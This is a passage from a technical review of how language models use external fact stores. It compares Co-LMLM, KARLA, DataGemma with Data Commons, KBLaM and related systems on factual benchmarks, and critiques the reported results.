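Feldman and colleagues measured perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia articles that the model hadn't seen. Most of the facts in these articles also appear in the ordinary English Wikipedia, from which the store was built. At 360 million weights, dynamic perplexity was 10.5 for Co-LMLM and 14.0 for a matched control. They also calculated a pessimistic version that includes the perplexity added both by predicting each marker and by real retrieval, a combination missing in 2025. Co-LMLM still had the lower perplexity.

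Coverage mattered more on general web pages. A store of 240 million items from Wikipedia gave poor results, and expanding it to 2.2 billion items with web text lowered perplexity substantially.

To measure factual precision, Feldman and colleagues used three sets of questions in addition to T-REx and FActScore. TriviaQA has broad trivia questions, the part of PopQA they used covers rarely viewed entities, and SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 difficult questions, each with a single undisputed answer. All the models below have about 360 million weights, and the ones with lookups use the Wikipedia store.

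| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, Wikipedia | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM with triples, Wikipedia | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Control, with web text | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Written questions, with web text | 15.4 | 43.2 | 7.5 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
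| Co-LMLM, with web text | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

The LMLM with triples is a rebuilt version that uses the same network as Co-LMLM and about twice as much usable training text as the original LMLM. Its FActScore is well below the 31.9% reported in 2025, but the two scores aren't comparable because the prompt, the list of people and the model that checked the claims all changed.

The "written questions" model retrieves pieces of text like Co-LMLM but writes its query as a question. It did much better than the LMLM with triples on PopQA, but about the same on TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. On those two, most of Co-LMLM's advantage therefore seems to come from searching with a vector rather than from dropping triples. This is only a rough estimate, because the written-question model also had extra web text. Vector queries are also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds each, while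 writing and encoding a question takes 29.

Co-LMLM did no better on T-REx than the version with triples, partly because it often didn't look anything up. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, the web-trained model's score rose from 54.5% to 59.3% on T-REx and from 21.7% to 27.6% on SimpleQA Verified.

Of 45 wrong PopQA answers examined, the model retrieved the wrong thing in 32, didn't look up what the question asked for in 12, and misused a correct value in only one. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that name, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books share the title, so finding the right entity is still a problem even without a graph.

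This time the evaluation included a matched comparison with text retrieval. Given four Wikipedia passages, the web-trained control beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5%) and T-REx (86.4%) but did worse on PopQA (33.9%) and SimpleQA Verified (15.3%). Co-LMLM given the same passages beat the control with passages on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on T-REx, so the two methods evidently find partly different facts.

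### The comparison with much larger models

Co-LMLM, which has 360 million weights, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is in line with GPT-4o-mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 2. The scores of those models come from a public leaderboard, and the benchmark's full title describes it as a measure of parametric knowledge, so the larger models were answering from their weights alone, while Co-LMLM could consult 240 million stored items. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored 0.5%.

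The result shows that a very small model can answer hard factual questions if it has a good store, but the larger models couldn't search, and Co-LMLM might not beat them if they could. Those models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models can hold many facts in their weights, as Calderon and colleagues' test of Gemini-3-Pro showed. A fairer comparison is with the control model of the same size that had Wikipedia passages. Co-LMLM beat that control by 6.4 points.

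### What the model loses without relations

A written query such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) shows which fact the model was looking up. If the database returns a birthplace instead, the mistake is obvious. With Co-LMLM, a reader can see the returned text and its source, but the query is a list of numbers, so it may be hard to tell whether a wrong result came from the query or the retrieval.

Triples also organise the facts. Someone can list everything a graph contains about Napoleon, or find people with no birth date or with two. In Co-LMLM's store, the same date may appear as many separate pieces of text, none with a labelled subject, so correcting a fact means finding all of them. The keys also depend on the model that computed them, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the store after further training. Triples in words can be reused with another model.

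The LMLM with triples did poorly on questions that need two facts, although relations should in principle help by letting a model follow one triple to the next. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) tested it on four sets of these questions, allowing two lookups per question, and it got no more than 1.1% right on any set. Co-LMLM got between 3.5% and 11.4%, though it had also learned from much more text. The version with triples did best on PopQA, with 25.6%, probably because PopQA's questions come from Wikidata triples. Its advantage seems to depend on the question having the same form as the stored fact.

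### Memorising or retrieving as models grow

Lookups help small models most in these experiments, and it isn't clear how much they would help larger ones. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and gave them passages from text stores of different sizes. A store with one token per weight provided a median of 91% of the largest improvement they observed, though some stores were 20 times bigger.

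Smaller models gained more in the probability they gave the right answer, while larger models gained more in accuracy on most of the multiple-choice tests. A small model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still give a wrong answer a higher one.

Models with at least 728 million weights still got 72% to 92% of the improvement when their stores held only text from their own training, so much of the benefit didn't come from new information. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often have a fact in their weights but can't recall it. Singh and colleagues also found that retrieval could replace further training only once a model had trained on about five tokens per weight. Presumably a model must first learn enough language to use what it retrieves.

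Most of their nine tests cover science, common sense or reasoning, so the early levelling-off may not apply to rare facts. A small store is unlikely to contain an obscure footballer's birth date, for example, and Feldman and colleagues' tests on web text suggest that a larger store can still help a lot.

It is also uncertain whether a model has to learn lookups during pretraining. *Toolformer* (2023) added them afterwards by fine-tuning existing models to use a calculator, a question-answering system and Wikipedia search. The tools helped only models with about 775 million weights or more, except for Wikipedia search, which smaller models could also use. This suggests that small models, at least, may benefit from learning lookups during pretraining.

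Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by pretraining models to write web searches, again leaving the results out of the loss. They compared each one with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing power, and gave both the same search results. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the search-trained model was ahead by 17.3 percentage points at 400 million weights, 11.7 at 1.4 billion and 8.1 at 3.3 billion. After they fine-tuned both kinds of model on conversations with many searches, the differences shrank to 3.8, 2.9 and 2.5 points. Learning to search from the start still helped, but fine-tuning an existing model made up most of the difference with much less training. KARLA also starts from an existing model, which it trains to use a knowledge graph.

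## Teaching an existing model to query an existing graph

KARLA teaches an existing language model to use an existing knowledge graph, whereas an LMLM learns language from scratch and its database comes from its own training text. Crespin and colleagues started with four Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They connected them to YAGO, which has 49 million entities and 109 million facts, and separately to PrimeKG, a biomedical graph of diseases, drugs and proteins. Training leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts only some small added matrices (a method called LoRA) and the parts of the model that handle new tokens. As a result, each model needed only one graphics card.

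### One token per relation

KARLA adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for each relation in the graph, 99 for YAGO and 18 for PrimeKG, so it can't query a relation that the graph doesn't have. An LMLM writes its relations in words instead, which is how its database ended up with 8.5 million of them. Each new token in KARLA starts as the average of the vectors for the word pieces in the relation's name, so the token for "birth place" already carries some of the meaning of "birth" and "place" before training begins.

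Crespin and colleagues also trained a version that writes relations in words instead of special tokens. On PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, between 4% and 11% of its queries used a relation that YAGO doesn't have, but this did little harm to the answers. It scored 0.2 points higher than the special-token version at 1.7 billion weights and about 2 points lower at the other three sizes. The disadvantage of special tokens is that a new relation requires more training, though a new entity doesn't.

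### From prompt to sentence

Suppose the prompt is "Giuseppe Tornatore was born in". Tornatore is an Italian film director, and YAGO lists his birthplace as Bagheria. The descriptions in this example are invented, but the steps are KARLA's:

1. Before the model writes anything, a program looks for the name in the graph. A small network finds the ten entities most similar to it, and a separate Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion weights picks one of them using the surrounding text. The program replaces the name in the prompt with the entity's standard name and a short description, such as "Giuseppe Tornatore: Italian film director".
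2. The model writes the token for "birth place", followed by "Giuseppe Tornatore" between two markers. This is the query.
3. The program pauses the model, matches the subject to an entity in the same way as before, and finds the triple (Giuseppe Tornatore, birth place, Bagheria).
4. It inserts the value and its description, "Bagheria: town in Sicily".
5. The model continues with ", a small town in Sicily".

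Without the query, the markers and the descriptions, the sentence reads "Giuseppe Tornatore was born in Bagheria, a small town in Sicily".

The value appears only once in this sequence, and the program puts it there. An LMLM has to write the value again after receiving it, so its copy can differ. KARLA can't make this error, though it can still query for the wrong value. The model writes the words "a small town in Sicily" itself, from the description or from memory, so they can still be wrong.

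If the graph has no matching triple, the program inserts a failure token and the model completes the sentence from memory. To prepare the model for this, Crespin and colleagues replaced the answers to 10% of the training queries with the failure token. The token also shows a reader that what follows didn't come from the graph. But the model can state a fact without making a query at all, and then the reader gets no such warning.

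### Training text made from the graph

Crespin and colleagues generated the training text from the graph. Adding queries to ordinary articles would have meant identifying every entity and relation in them, and many relations would have been too rare to learn. Their procedure picks the relation it has used least, then a random entity that has this relation, then up to six of the entity's other relations. It continues until every relation has appeared at least 1,000 times, and it stops adding any relation that reaches 2,000. "Doctoral advisor" therefore appears at least half as often as "date of birth", although far fewer entities have a doctoral advisor listed.

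GPT-5 mini, a commercial model, turned each group of facts into a paragraph of about 250 tokens and marked the values. A program checked that each marked phrase matched its value and that no relation was missing. If a check failed, GPT-5 mini got up to two more attempts, and fewer than 0.5% of the groups failed every attempt. This produced 36,929 paragraphs for YAGO. With 100 examples per relation, the models got almost no queries right. Accuracy rose sharply at 500 examples and levelled off at 1,000.

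As in an LMLM, the training loss leaves out the values from the graph. However, the instructions for the YAGO paragraphs told GPT-5 mini to add unmarked general knowledge so that the text would read naturally. In the published example about Tornatore, these additions include his early work in documentary television. The loss includes them, so training also teaches the model to state facts without looking them up. The instructions for PrimeKG forbade unsupported additions, presumably because mistakes in medical text are more serious.

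The Tornatore example also marks "screenwriter" as an occupation from the graph, though the triples supplied with it list only "film director". The program's checks should have caught this.

### How often the queries are right

Crespin and colleagues tested the queries on 1,389 new YAGO paragraphs and 382 new PrimeKG paragraphs. They counted a query as correct if both its subject and its relation matched the marked text exactly.

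| Model size | YAGO | PrimeKG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 89.5% | 94.9% |
| 4 billion | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| 8 billion | 87.9% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the YAGO errors were in the relation, since the subject was right more than 99% of the time. Some of these errors may be harmless, because two relations can both suit a sentence. Oddly, the largest model did worse than the one half its size, and Crespin and colleagues don't explain why.

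The synthetic test paragraphs describe entities that weren't in the training text, but they come from the same procedure as the training paragraphs, with the same instructions to GPT-5 mini. Each one is about a single entity, so the model can usually get the subject right by repeating the name it used last time. A newspaper article that moves between several people would be much harder. These figures show that the models learned the task they practised, but they don't measure how well the models would query YAGO while writing ordinary text.

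The perplexity results have the same limitation. On the YAGO paragraphs, KARLA's perplexity averaged 5.89 across the four sizes, compared with 7.03 for the same models trained on the same paragraphs without queries. Like the normalised measure for LMLMs, this perplexity counts the query tokens and assumes that every query succeeds. It doesn't score the values, which make up 22% of the text, so the lower perplexity shows only that a query is easier to predict than the fact itself.

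### Answers and biographies

Crespin and colleagues then used two tests that GPT-5 mini hadn't written. The first was the part of PopQA with 1,399 questions about entities whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a week. The second was FActScore, with biographies of 100 people. They compared KARLA with three ways of using the same Qwen models without further training:

- The base model answers from memory.
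- In prompted tool use, the prompt lists YAGO's 99 relations, explains how to write a query and gives two or three examples.
- With graph facts in the prompt, a program finds the subject in YAGO and puts everything the graph states directly about it before the question.

The table also includes KARLA without the entity descriptions in its prompts. All scores are percentages.

| Test and model size | Base model | Prompted tool use | Graph facts in prompt | KARLA without descriptions | KARLA |
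|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, 0.6 billion | 16.4 | 15.4 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 78.6 |
| PopQA, 1.7 billion | 22.3 | 20.7 | 55.0 | 65.8 | 79.0 |
| PopQA, 4 billion | 23.4 | 41.7 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| PopQA, 8 billion | 27.3 | 35.7 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| FActScore, 0.6 billion | 22.8 | 24.4 | 53.1 | 24.5 | 53.0 |
| FActScore, 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 29.0 | 55.5 | 33.8 | 53.7 |
| FActScore, 4 billion | 24.2 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 39.1 | 58.9 |
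| FActScore, 8 billion | 26.4 | 32.2 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 57.3 |

On PopQA, the smallest KARLA model scored about 20 points higher than the largest model that was given the facts in its prompt. Size hardly mattered once a model could query the graph, as one would expect if the answers come from the graph and not from the weights.

Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names in the PopQA questions with full Wikipedia titles, so KARLA rarely had to work out which of several entities a name referred to. When they removed the second model, which chooses among the ten candidates, scores changed by only about a point. They expect choosing among candidates to matter much more in real use.

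On biographies, KARLA does better than putting graph facts in the prompt only at 4 billion weights. The two methods are level at 0.6 billion, and the prompt method is ahead by 1.8 points at 1.7 billion and by 0.9 points at 8 billion. These results, from the paper's table, contradict its statement that KARLA does better on both tests.

KARLA's biographies contain about 41 claims on average, compared with about 31 when the facts are in the prompt. Multiplying these averages by the scores suggests that, at each size, a KARLA biography has roughly five or six more supported claims and three to six more unsupported ones. Crespin and colleagues count the extra claims in KARLA's favour, since it didn't get its score by writing cautiously. Whether writing more is better depends on how much harm a false claim does.

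Prompted tool use may look worse here than it would in practice. The models were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and a failed query left a blank in the text instead of a failure token. Many current models have been trained extensively to use tools and would probably write better queries from the same list of relations. The comparison shows that training helps small base models, but it doesn't show that KARLA would beat a current assistant with access to YAGO.

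### What the descriptions contribute

Without descriptions in the prompt, KARLA lost 13 to 23 points on PopQA and 19 to 28 points on FActScore. On biographies, this version is 18 to 29 points behind putting graph facts in the prompt, according to Crespin and colleagues' table, although they describe it as only slightly behind. At 0.6 billion weights, it is barely better than the base model.

A description can help the model choose a query. Most models can query the population of Paris without a description, but may not find a suitable query for 9-hydroxyrisperidone, an example from the paper. If the description identifies it as a drug, the model can query what it treats. But a description can also contain the answer, so the model can respond without a query. For example, "Italian film director" gives Tornatore's occupation.

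Another test suggests that such giveaways were rare on PopQA. When every query failed, KARLA scored within 1.4 points of the base model at all four sizes. The paper's definition of this test implies that the prompts still included the descriptions, so the scores would have been higher if the descriptions had contained many of the answers. On biographies, KARLA with failed queries scored up to 9.6 points higher than the base model. The descriptions may have supplied some of the claims, but practice at writing encyclopedia paragraphs may also explain part of the difference.

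The values have descriptions too, and the test with failed queries can't rule out a leak through them. PopQA's scoring only checks whether the right answer appears in the output. If a question asks for a country and the model queries the wrong relation, an answer like "Bagheria: town in Italy" would still contain "Italy". Unless Crespin and colleagues removed the descriptions before scoring, some wrong queries may have counted as correct.

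KARLA may also depend on descriptions less than the drop suggests. Crespin and colleagues removed them only at test time, from models trained with them. A model trained without descriptions might perform better.

### The LMLM scores

Crespin and colleagues also list scores for two LMLMs, but mislabel them. Their table gives 52.0% on PopQA and 23.9% on FActScore for a Llama-style model with 382 million weights, and 50.8% and 31.9% for a GPT-2 model with 774 million. According to *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), the first pair belongs to a GPT-2-style LMLM with 355 million weights and the second to the Llama-style model with 382 million. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues never trained an LMLM with 774 million weights. The GPT-2 model of that size in their table is OpenAI's original, which does no lookups and scored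 18.5% and 17.4%.

With the right labels, the better of the two on biographies is about two-thirds the size of the smallest KARLA model. KARLA still scores much higher on both tests. But without descriptions, the smallest KARLA model gets 24.5% on FActScore, below the LMLM's 31.9%. The systems also differ in their databases and in how they learned language, so we can't tell from these scores which way of training lookups is better.

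### Putting triples in the prompt

Putting facts in the prompt is the more common way to connect a language model to a graph, because it works with any model and needs no training. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) describes an early version. For the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", the system finds the entity Lady Susan in the graph and collects its triples. It writes each triple as text, for example "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)", and places them before the question with a sentence explaining what they are.

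The difficulty is that an entity can have many facts. In one of Baek and colleagues' test sets, 27% of the questions concerned entities with more than 1,000 triples. Their system therefore turns the question and each triple into vectors and keeps only the triples most similar to the question. This filter can drop the fact needed to answer the question, especially if the question and the graph use different words for the relation.

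A model with the facts in its prompt has to find the right triple, use it over what it learned in training, and copy the value correctly. KARLA's model also has to find the right relation, but the program copies the value into the sentence, even if it conflicts with what the model learned. However, a model with the facts in its prompt can use relations newly added to the graph. It can also choose from all of an entity's awards the one that suits the sentence, while KARLA gets one at random.

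Better scores don't necessarily mean that a model has read the triples carefully. When Baek and colleagues added random facts about the entity in the question, the accuracy of T5, which has 0.8 billion weights, rose from 7.0% to 21.6% on one set of questions. Some of the random facts must have contained the answer, and a short list of names makes guessing easier. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, improved only from 63.6% to 65.9%.

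Models also make mistakes when the prompt contains the right triple. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, studied this with film questions that each require a single fact. They gave Llama 2 7B up to 20 triples per question, always including those that link the question to its answer. They compared right and wrong answers using two measurements from inside the network.

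The first is based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It takes the share of attention on the linking triples and subtracts the share on everything else. If 70% goes to the linking triples and 30% elsewhere, the result is 0.4. The second compares the model's vector for each token of the answer with its vectors for the triples, and takes the highest cosine similarity:

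alignment = average over answer tokens of max cos(vector of token, vector of triple)

Wrong answers tended to have low alignment, meaning that the model's internal state while answering didn't resemble any of the triples. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model reverting to its parametric memory. They also associate wrong answers with too much attention on the linking triples, which is puzzling, because the linking triple contains the answer to these questions. Both results are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the errors. They are consistent with the PopQA scores above, where models with the facts in the prompt got more than 40% of the questions wrong, while KARLA got about 20% wrong using the same graph.

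### A query beside the model's own figure

Statistics are harder to look up than birthplaces because a figure such as an unemployment rate depends on the place, the year and the definition, and a figure for the wrong year looks as plausible as the right one. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Google worked on this problem by connecting the company's open Gemma models to Data Commons, a knowledge graph with more than 250 billion data points of public statistics from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. Google released the resulting models as DataGemma.

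Data Commons has millions of variables, so giving each one its own token, as KARLA does for 99 relations, would be impractical. DataGemma instead writes its queries as ordinary questions. Next to each statistic it gives from memory, it writes a question requesting the same figure, with the place, the variable and sometimes the date. Radhakrishnan and colleagues taught it to do this with about 400 example answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, inserted the questions into the answers, and people corrected them.

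A separate program turns each question into a database query. It finds the variable by comparing vectors, the place by matching names, and words such as "highest" with fixed patterns. It then fits these parts into a template such as "How many XX in YY". The reader sees both the model's figure and the one from Data Commons, with its source. DataGemma retrieves a value to check a figure that the model gives from memory, while KARLA and the LMLMs retrieve one to write the sentence.

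Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested two sizes of the model on 101 questions they wrote themselves. The percentages below are for the cases where Data Commons returned a figure.

| | 7 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries written by the model | 793 | 407 |
| Queries that returned a figure | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
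| Both correct | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The returned figures were correct far more often than the model's own. But the accuracy gain given in the paper's summary, from between 5% and 17% to about 58%, excludes all queries that returned nothing. When those are included, the smaller model got a correct figure from Data Commons for about 27% of its queries and the larger one for about 16%.

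The paper is also inconsistent about how often a query returned anything. The figure is 23% to 24% in the text, but the counts in the table give 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. Queries failed most often because Data Commons didn't have the data, which happened with 30.0% of the smaller model's queries and 36.6% of the larger one's.

The program that interprets the questions was the main cause of wrong figures. In 26.5% of cases for the smaller model and 21.1% for the larger one, it returned a related statistic instead of the right one, often because the right one was missing. In another 7% of cases, the model's question didn't fit the sentence. These errors are worse than a failed query because the reader gets a wrong number attributed to a reputable source. The table also implies that for 7% of the larger model's figures, the model was right and Data Commons was wrong.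 Showing both numbers reveals the disagreement, but the reader still has to decide which to believe.

The training may partly explain the low scores for the model's own figures. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their models wrote more statistics than the original Gemma models, and that the smaller one seemed more prone to making them up. They didn't measure how accurate the original models' figures were. In side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred DataGemma's answers to the original model's 62% of the time for the smaller size and 76% for the larger. The raters seemed to like answers with statistics, so these preferences are poor evidence of accuracy.

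### Tables in the prompt

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried putting the data in the prompt. A fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 or 27 billion parameters breaks the user's question into simpler ones, and Data Commons returns a table for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro then uses the tables to write the answer. Comparing all US states or all countries can produce long tables. The prompts averaged 38,000 tokens, and the longest had 348,000.

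When the two Gemma models wrote the questions, 98.6% and 98.9% of the statistics in Gemini's answers matched the tables. Without tables, Gemini gave just 28 statistics, and only 39% of them were accurate. These figures aren't fully comparable, because a number that matches its table can still be wrong if the table is wrong or answers a different question.

Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the numbers. Its conclusions were accurate 71.9% of the time with the smaller Gemma model and 76.4% with the larger. Some of the rest were false, such as a list of the top five countries that left one out. Others went beyond the data. For example, Gemini took a median age of 35 to mean that a place had many young professionals and families.

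When tables from Data Commons were available, they made the numbers accurate, but only 24 of the 101 answers used its statistics with the smaller Gemma model, and 29 with the larger. Missing data was again a common reason, but often the Gemma model had generated incomplete or wrong questions.

### Data Commons since 2024

Google has since made Data Commons available to other models, which can use it without special training. In September 2025 it launched a server based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. Google (2025) presented the server as part of its effort to reduce false statements by language models. At first, users had to run the software on their own computers. According to Moscoe (2026), this ruled it out for some high-security environments. Google has hosted the server as a free service since February 2026 (Data Commons,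 2026).

In this design the model gets a small set of tools and chooses when to use them, much like the prompted tool use in Crespin and colleagues' tests. Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, last updated in November 2026, lists six tools. Some search for variables, one gives a variable's sources and dates, and others fetch the figures for a place, for all the places within it, or for pairs of places, such as rice exports from Sri Lanka to Australia. A model can check which variables exist before requesting a number. This should prevent some of the failed queries that DataGemma produced, because DataGemma could not check what the database contained before writing its question.

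The server covers only part of what a knowledge graph can offer. It doesn't support events or entities other than places, and a model can't use it to follow relations from one entity to another.

The model also still has to interpret the figures. Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* suggests, for example, using the server to produce a report on income and diabetes in US counties, which requires the kind of conclusions that Gemini often got wrong in 2024. Newer models are probably better at this, but the Data Commons documentation still advises users to double-check the responses.

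## Supplying facts as vectors inside the attention layers

A fact can also enter a language model as numbers, without a query or added text in the prompt. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLAM*, turned each triple into a pair of vectors that the model's attention layers read directly. Their system, KBLaM, needs no separate search program, and the computing resources it uses grow more slowly than those for a long prompt as facts are added. However, the model never receives the words of the stored value, so it has to write them itself and often changes them.

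### Rectangular attention

In each attention layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. (This "value" is not the value in a triple.) The transformer compares the query of token n with the keys of all tokens up to n, then averages their value vectors, giving more weight to better matches.

KBLaM adds the facts to this average. For (Super Mario Land, publisher, Nintendo), a sentence encoder, which is a network that turns text into a vector, makes a key from "The publisher of Super Mario Land" and a value vector from "Nintendo". Small trained matrices convert both vectors into the format that each layer uses. The output for token n is then

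y_n = ( Σ_m exp(s_nm) · u_m + Σ_i exp(w_ni) · v_i ) / ( Σ_m exp(s_nm) + Σ_i exp(w_ni) )

where m runs over the facts and i over the tokens up to n. The value vectors are u_m for facts and v_i for tokens. The scores s_nm and w_ni measure how well token n matches each fact's key and each token's key. Without any facts, the formula is the ordinary one for attention.

The tokens attend to the facts and to each other, but the facts don't attend to anything. The scores for N tokens and M facts therefore form a rectangle of N by (M + N), so Wang and colleagues call the method rectangular attention. A question of 20 tokens with 10,000 facts needs about 200,000 scores. If the same facts were text in the prompt, at 20 tokens each, it would need about 20 billion. Since the facts are independent, their order makes no difference, and a program can replace a fact by changing only its pair of vectors.

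Wang and colleagues kept the original weights of Llama 3 8B fixed and trained only the conversion matrices and the part that computes queries for the facts. Training took one or two days on one graphics card. The training questions were about 120,000 synthetic triples generated with GPT, and each question came with a store of 10 to 100 triples. The matrices are supposed to learn a general translation from the encoder's vectors to the language model's, so that new facts need no further training.

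### An example with three facts

Suppose the store contains three facts about Super Mario Land and the prompt asks who published it. At one layer, the last token of the prompt might have these weights, which are invented and leave out a correction described below:

| Source | exp(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher: Nintendo | 6 | 60% |
| Publication date: 21 April 1989 | 1 | 10% |
| Platform: Game Boy | 1 | 10% |
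| All the tokens of the prompt | 2 | 20% |

The output is 0.6 times the vector for Nintendo, plus 0.1 times the vector for the date, and so on. The model passes this mixture to the next layer, which does the same with its own vectors. After the last layer, the model picks a token from its general vocabulary.

If we add 997 unrelated facts, each with a weight of 1, Nintendo's share falls to 6/1,007, or 0.6%, and the prompt's share falls to 0.2%. To limit how much a large store reduces the prompt's share, KBLaM multiplies the weight of every fact by 100/M, where M is the number of facts in the store. It uses 100 because the largest store in training had 100 facts. With 1,000 facts, the factor is 0.1, and the prompt's share rises to 2%.

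Nintendo's share stays at about 0.6%, though, because the factor reduces the weight of right and wrong facts equally. The more facts the store holds, the further the right fact must score above the others to keep the same share. With three facts, a score 1.8 higher than the others gave Nintendo 75% of the weight that went to facts. Among 1,000 facts, its score would have to be 8.0 higher.

### Spelling out the value

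A copying mechanism can take words only from the stored value, whereas in KBLaM the vector for Nintendo makes the token "Nintendo" more likely, but the model can still output "Sega". The encoder also has to fit every value, from a single word to a long description, into a vector of the same length.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information and is a problem for exact names and numbers. Their tests hardly measure this problem, because they asked only for descriptions, objectives and purposes. They scored most answers with BERTScore, which compares word vectors and so gives credit for paraphrases.

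Their sample answers show how the model changed facts. The invented project Tidal Surge aims "to generate clean and sustainable energy", but the model wrote "renewable" instead of "sustainable". The changes were larger for facts from the emails of the energy company Enron, which don't resemble the training data. For the oil company Unocal, the stored objective was to secure funds from OPIC, a US government agency, for offshore oil and gas projects. The model wrote that Unocal's objectives included securing offshore oil and gas reserves, which changes the aim and omits the agency. When given the same facts as text in its prompt, the unmodified Llama model kept the original wording in both cases.

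*SR-KI* (Yu, Huang and Liu, 2025) tested values that are mostly names, using Chinese-language facts from Wikidata and the model Qwen 2.5 7B. With 100 entries in the store, KBLaM's values had an average BERTScore of 0.87, compared with 0.99 when the entries were in the prompt. BERTScore doesn't measure how many names were exactly right, but the difference is consistent with the sample answers.

### When no fact matches

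The attention formula always gives the facts some weight, even if none is relevant. KBLaM has no similarity cut-off like the one in an LMLM's database, so it has to learn to refuse by training on questions about missing facts.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 questions, 20 of which had no answer in the store. As the store grew, the model kept refusing about the same share of those 20 but refused more of the questions it could have answered. Putting the facts in the prompt instead caused the same problem at smaller store sizes. Yu and colleagues found a more serious failure in their tests, where both KBLaM and their own system, SR-KI, had trouble refusing unanswerable questions once the store exceeded 1,000 entries.

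Refusal also depends on how many layers receive the facts. When Wang and colleagues supplied them at every third layer, the model's answers were about as good as before, but it wrongly refused more often. With facts at every tenth layer, it never refused.

### Larger stores

Wang and colleagues report that KBLaM can use more than 10,000 triples on one graphics card with little loss in quality. It did much worse on Wikidata. Yu and colleagues gave every fact a random letter as an ID and asked for both the value and the letter:

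| Entries in the store | KBLaM, correct ID | SR-KI, correct ID | KBLaM, BERTScore of value | SR-KI, BERTScore of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.3% | 98.4% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 78.2% | 94.7% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 86.8% | −1.15 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 78.0% | −1.27 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 69.4% | out of memory | 0.60 |

KBLaM scored about −1.27 on every type of question, which suggests that it was no longer producing usable answers. The IDs have their own entries, so 40,000 entries seem to correspond to about 20,000 facts.

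SR-KI uses the same kind of vectors as KBLaM but also trains the attention to pick the right ones. Yu and colleagues supplied the correct facts at one layer at a time, with wrong facts at the others, and found that the 25th layer mattered most. They then added a contrastive loss at that layer. Like Co-LMLM's, it compares the attention score of the right entry with those of the highest-scoring wrong ones. When answering a question, SR-KI keeps the 100 best entries at this layer and uses only those in all later layers. This removes most of the irrelevant facts that diluted Nintendo's share in the example.

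With 40,000 entries, SR-KI fits on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, and 96% of the right entries are among the 100 it keeps. It gives the correct ID only 69.4% of the time, so many of its errors must occur after it has kept the right entry. Replacing the names and relations in the questions with aliases lowered this accuracy to 52.3%.

*AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) scales to a billion triples. It groups similar keys into clusters and the clusters into larger clusters. At that size, it first compares the query with 1,000 top-level keys and keeps the best 128. These lead to 128,000 middle-level keys, of which it keeps 64. Those lead to 64,000 individual facts, and the best 16 enter the attention formula. It therefore computes 193,000 scores instead of a billion.

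This takes less than 20 GB of graphics memory, while KBLaM needs more than 40 GB for 100,000 triples. But the rest of the store has to stay in the computer's main memory. The encoder in the main tests produces vectors of 384 numbers, so a billion keys and their values would take at least 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per number.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy only up to 10,000 triples. The table shows how often the right fact received the most attention, on facts from the Enron emails and two large, automatically built graphs:

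| Triples | Enron | ATLAS-Pes2o | ATLAS-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.3% | 87.3% | 89.1% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 52.7% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 21.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% |

KBLaM reached at most 9.1% with 10,000 triples. AtlasKV's advantage comes largely from its training data, which has a wide variety of relations, whereas KBLaM's has only three. But accuracy falls steeply as the store grows, and there is no reason to expect good results with a billion triples. With 10,000 triples from ATLAS-Pes2o, clustering lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 16.4%, although Huang and colleagues write that it causes no big drop in performance.

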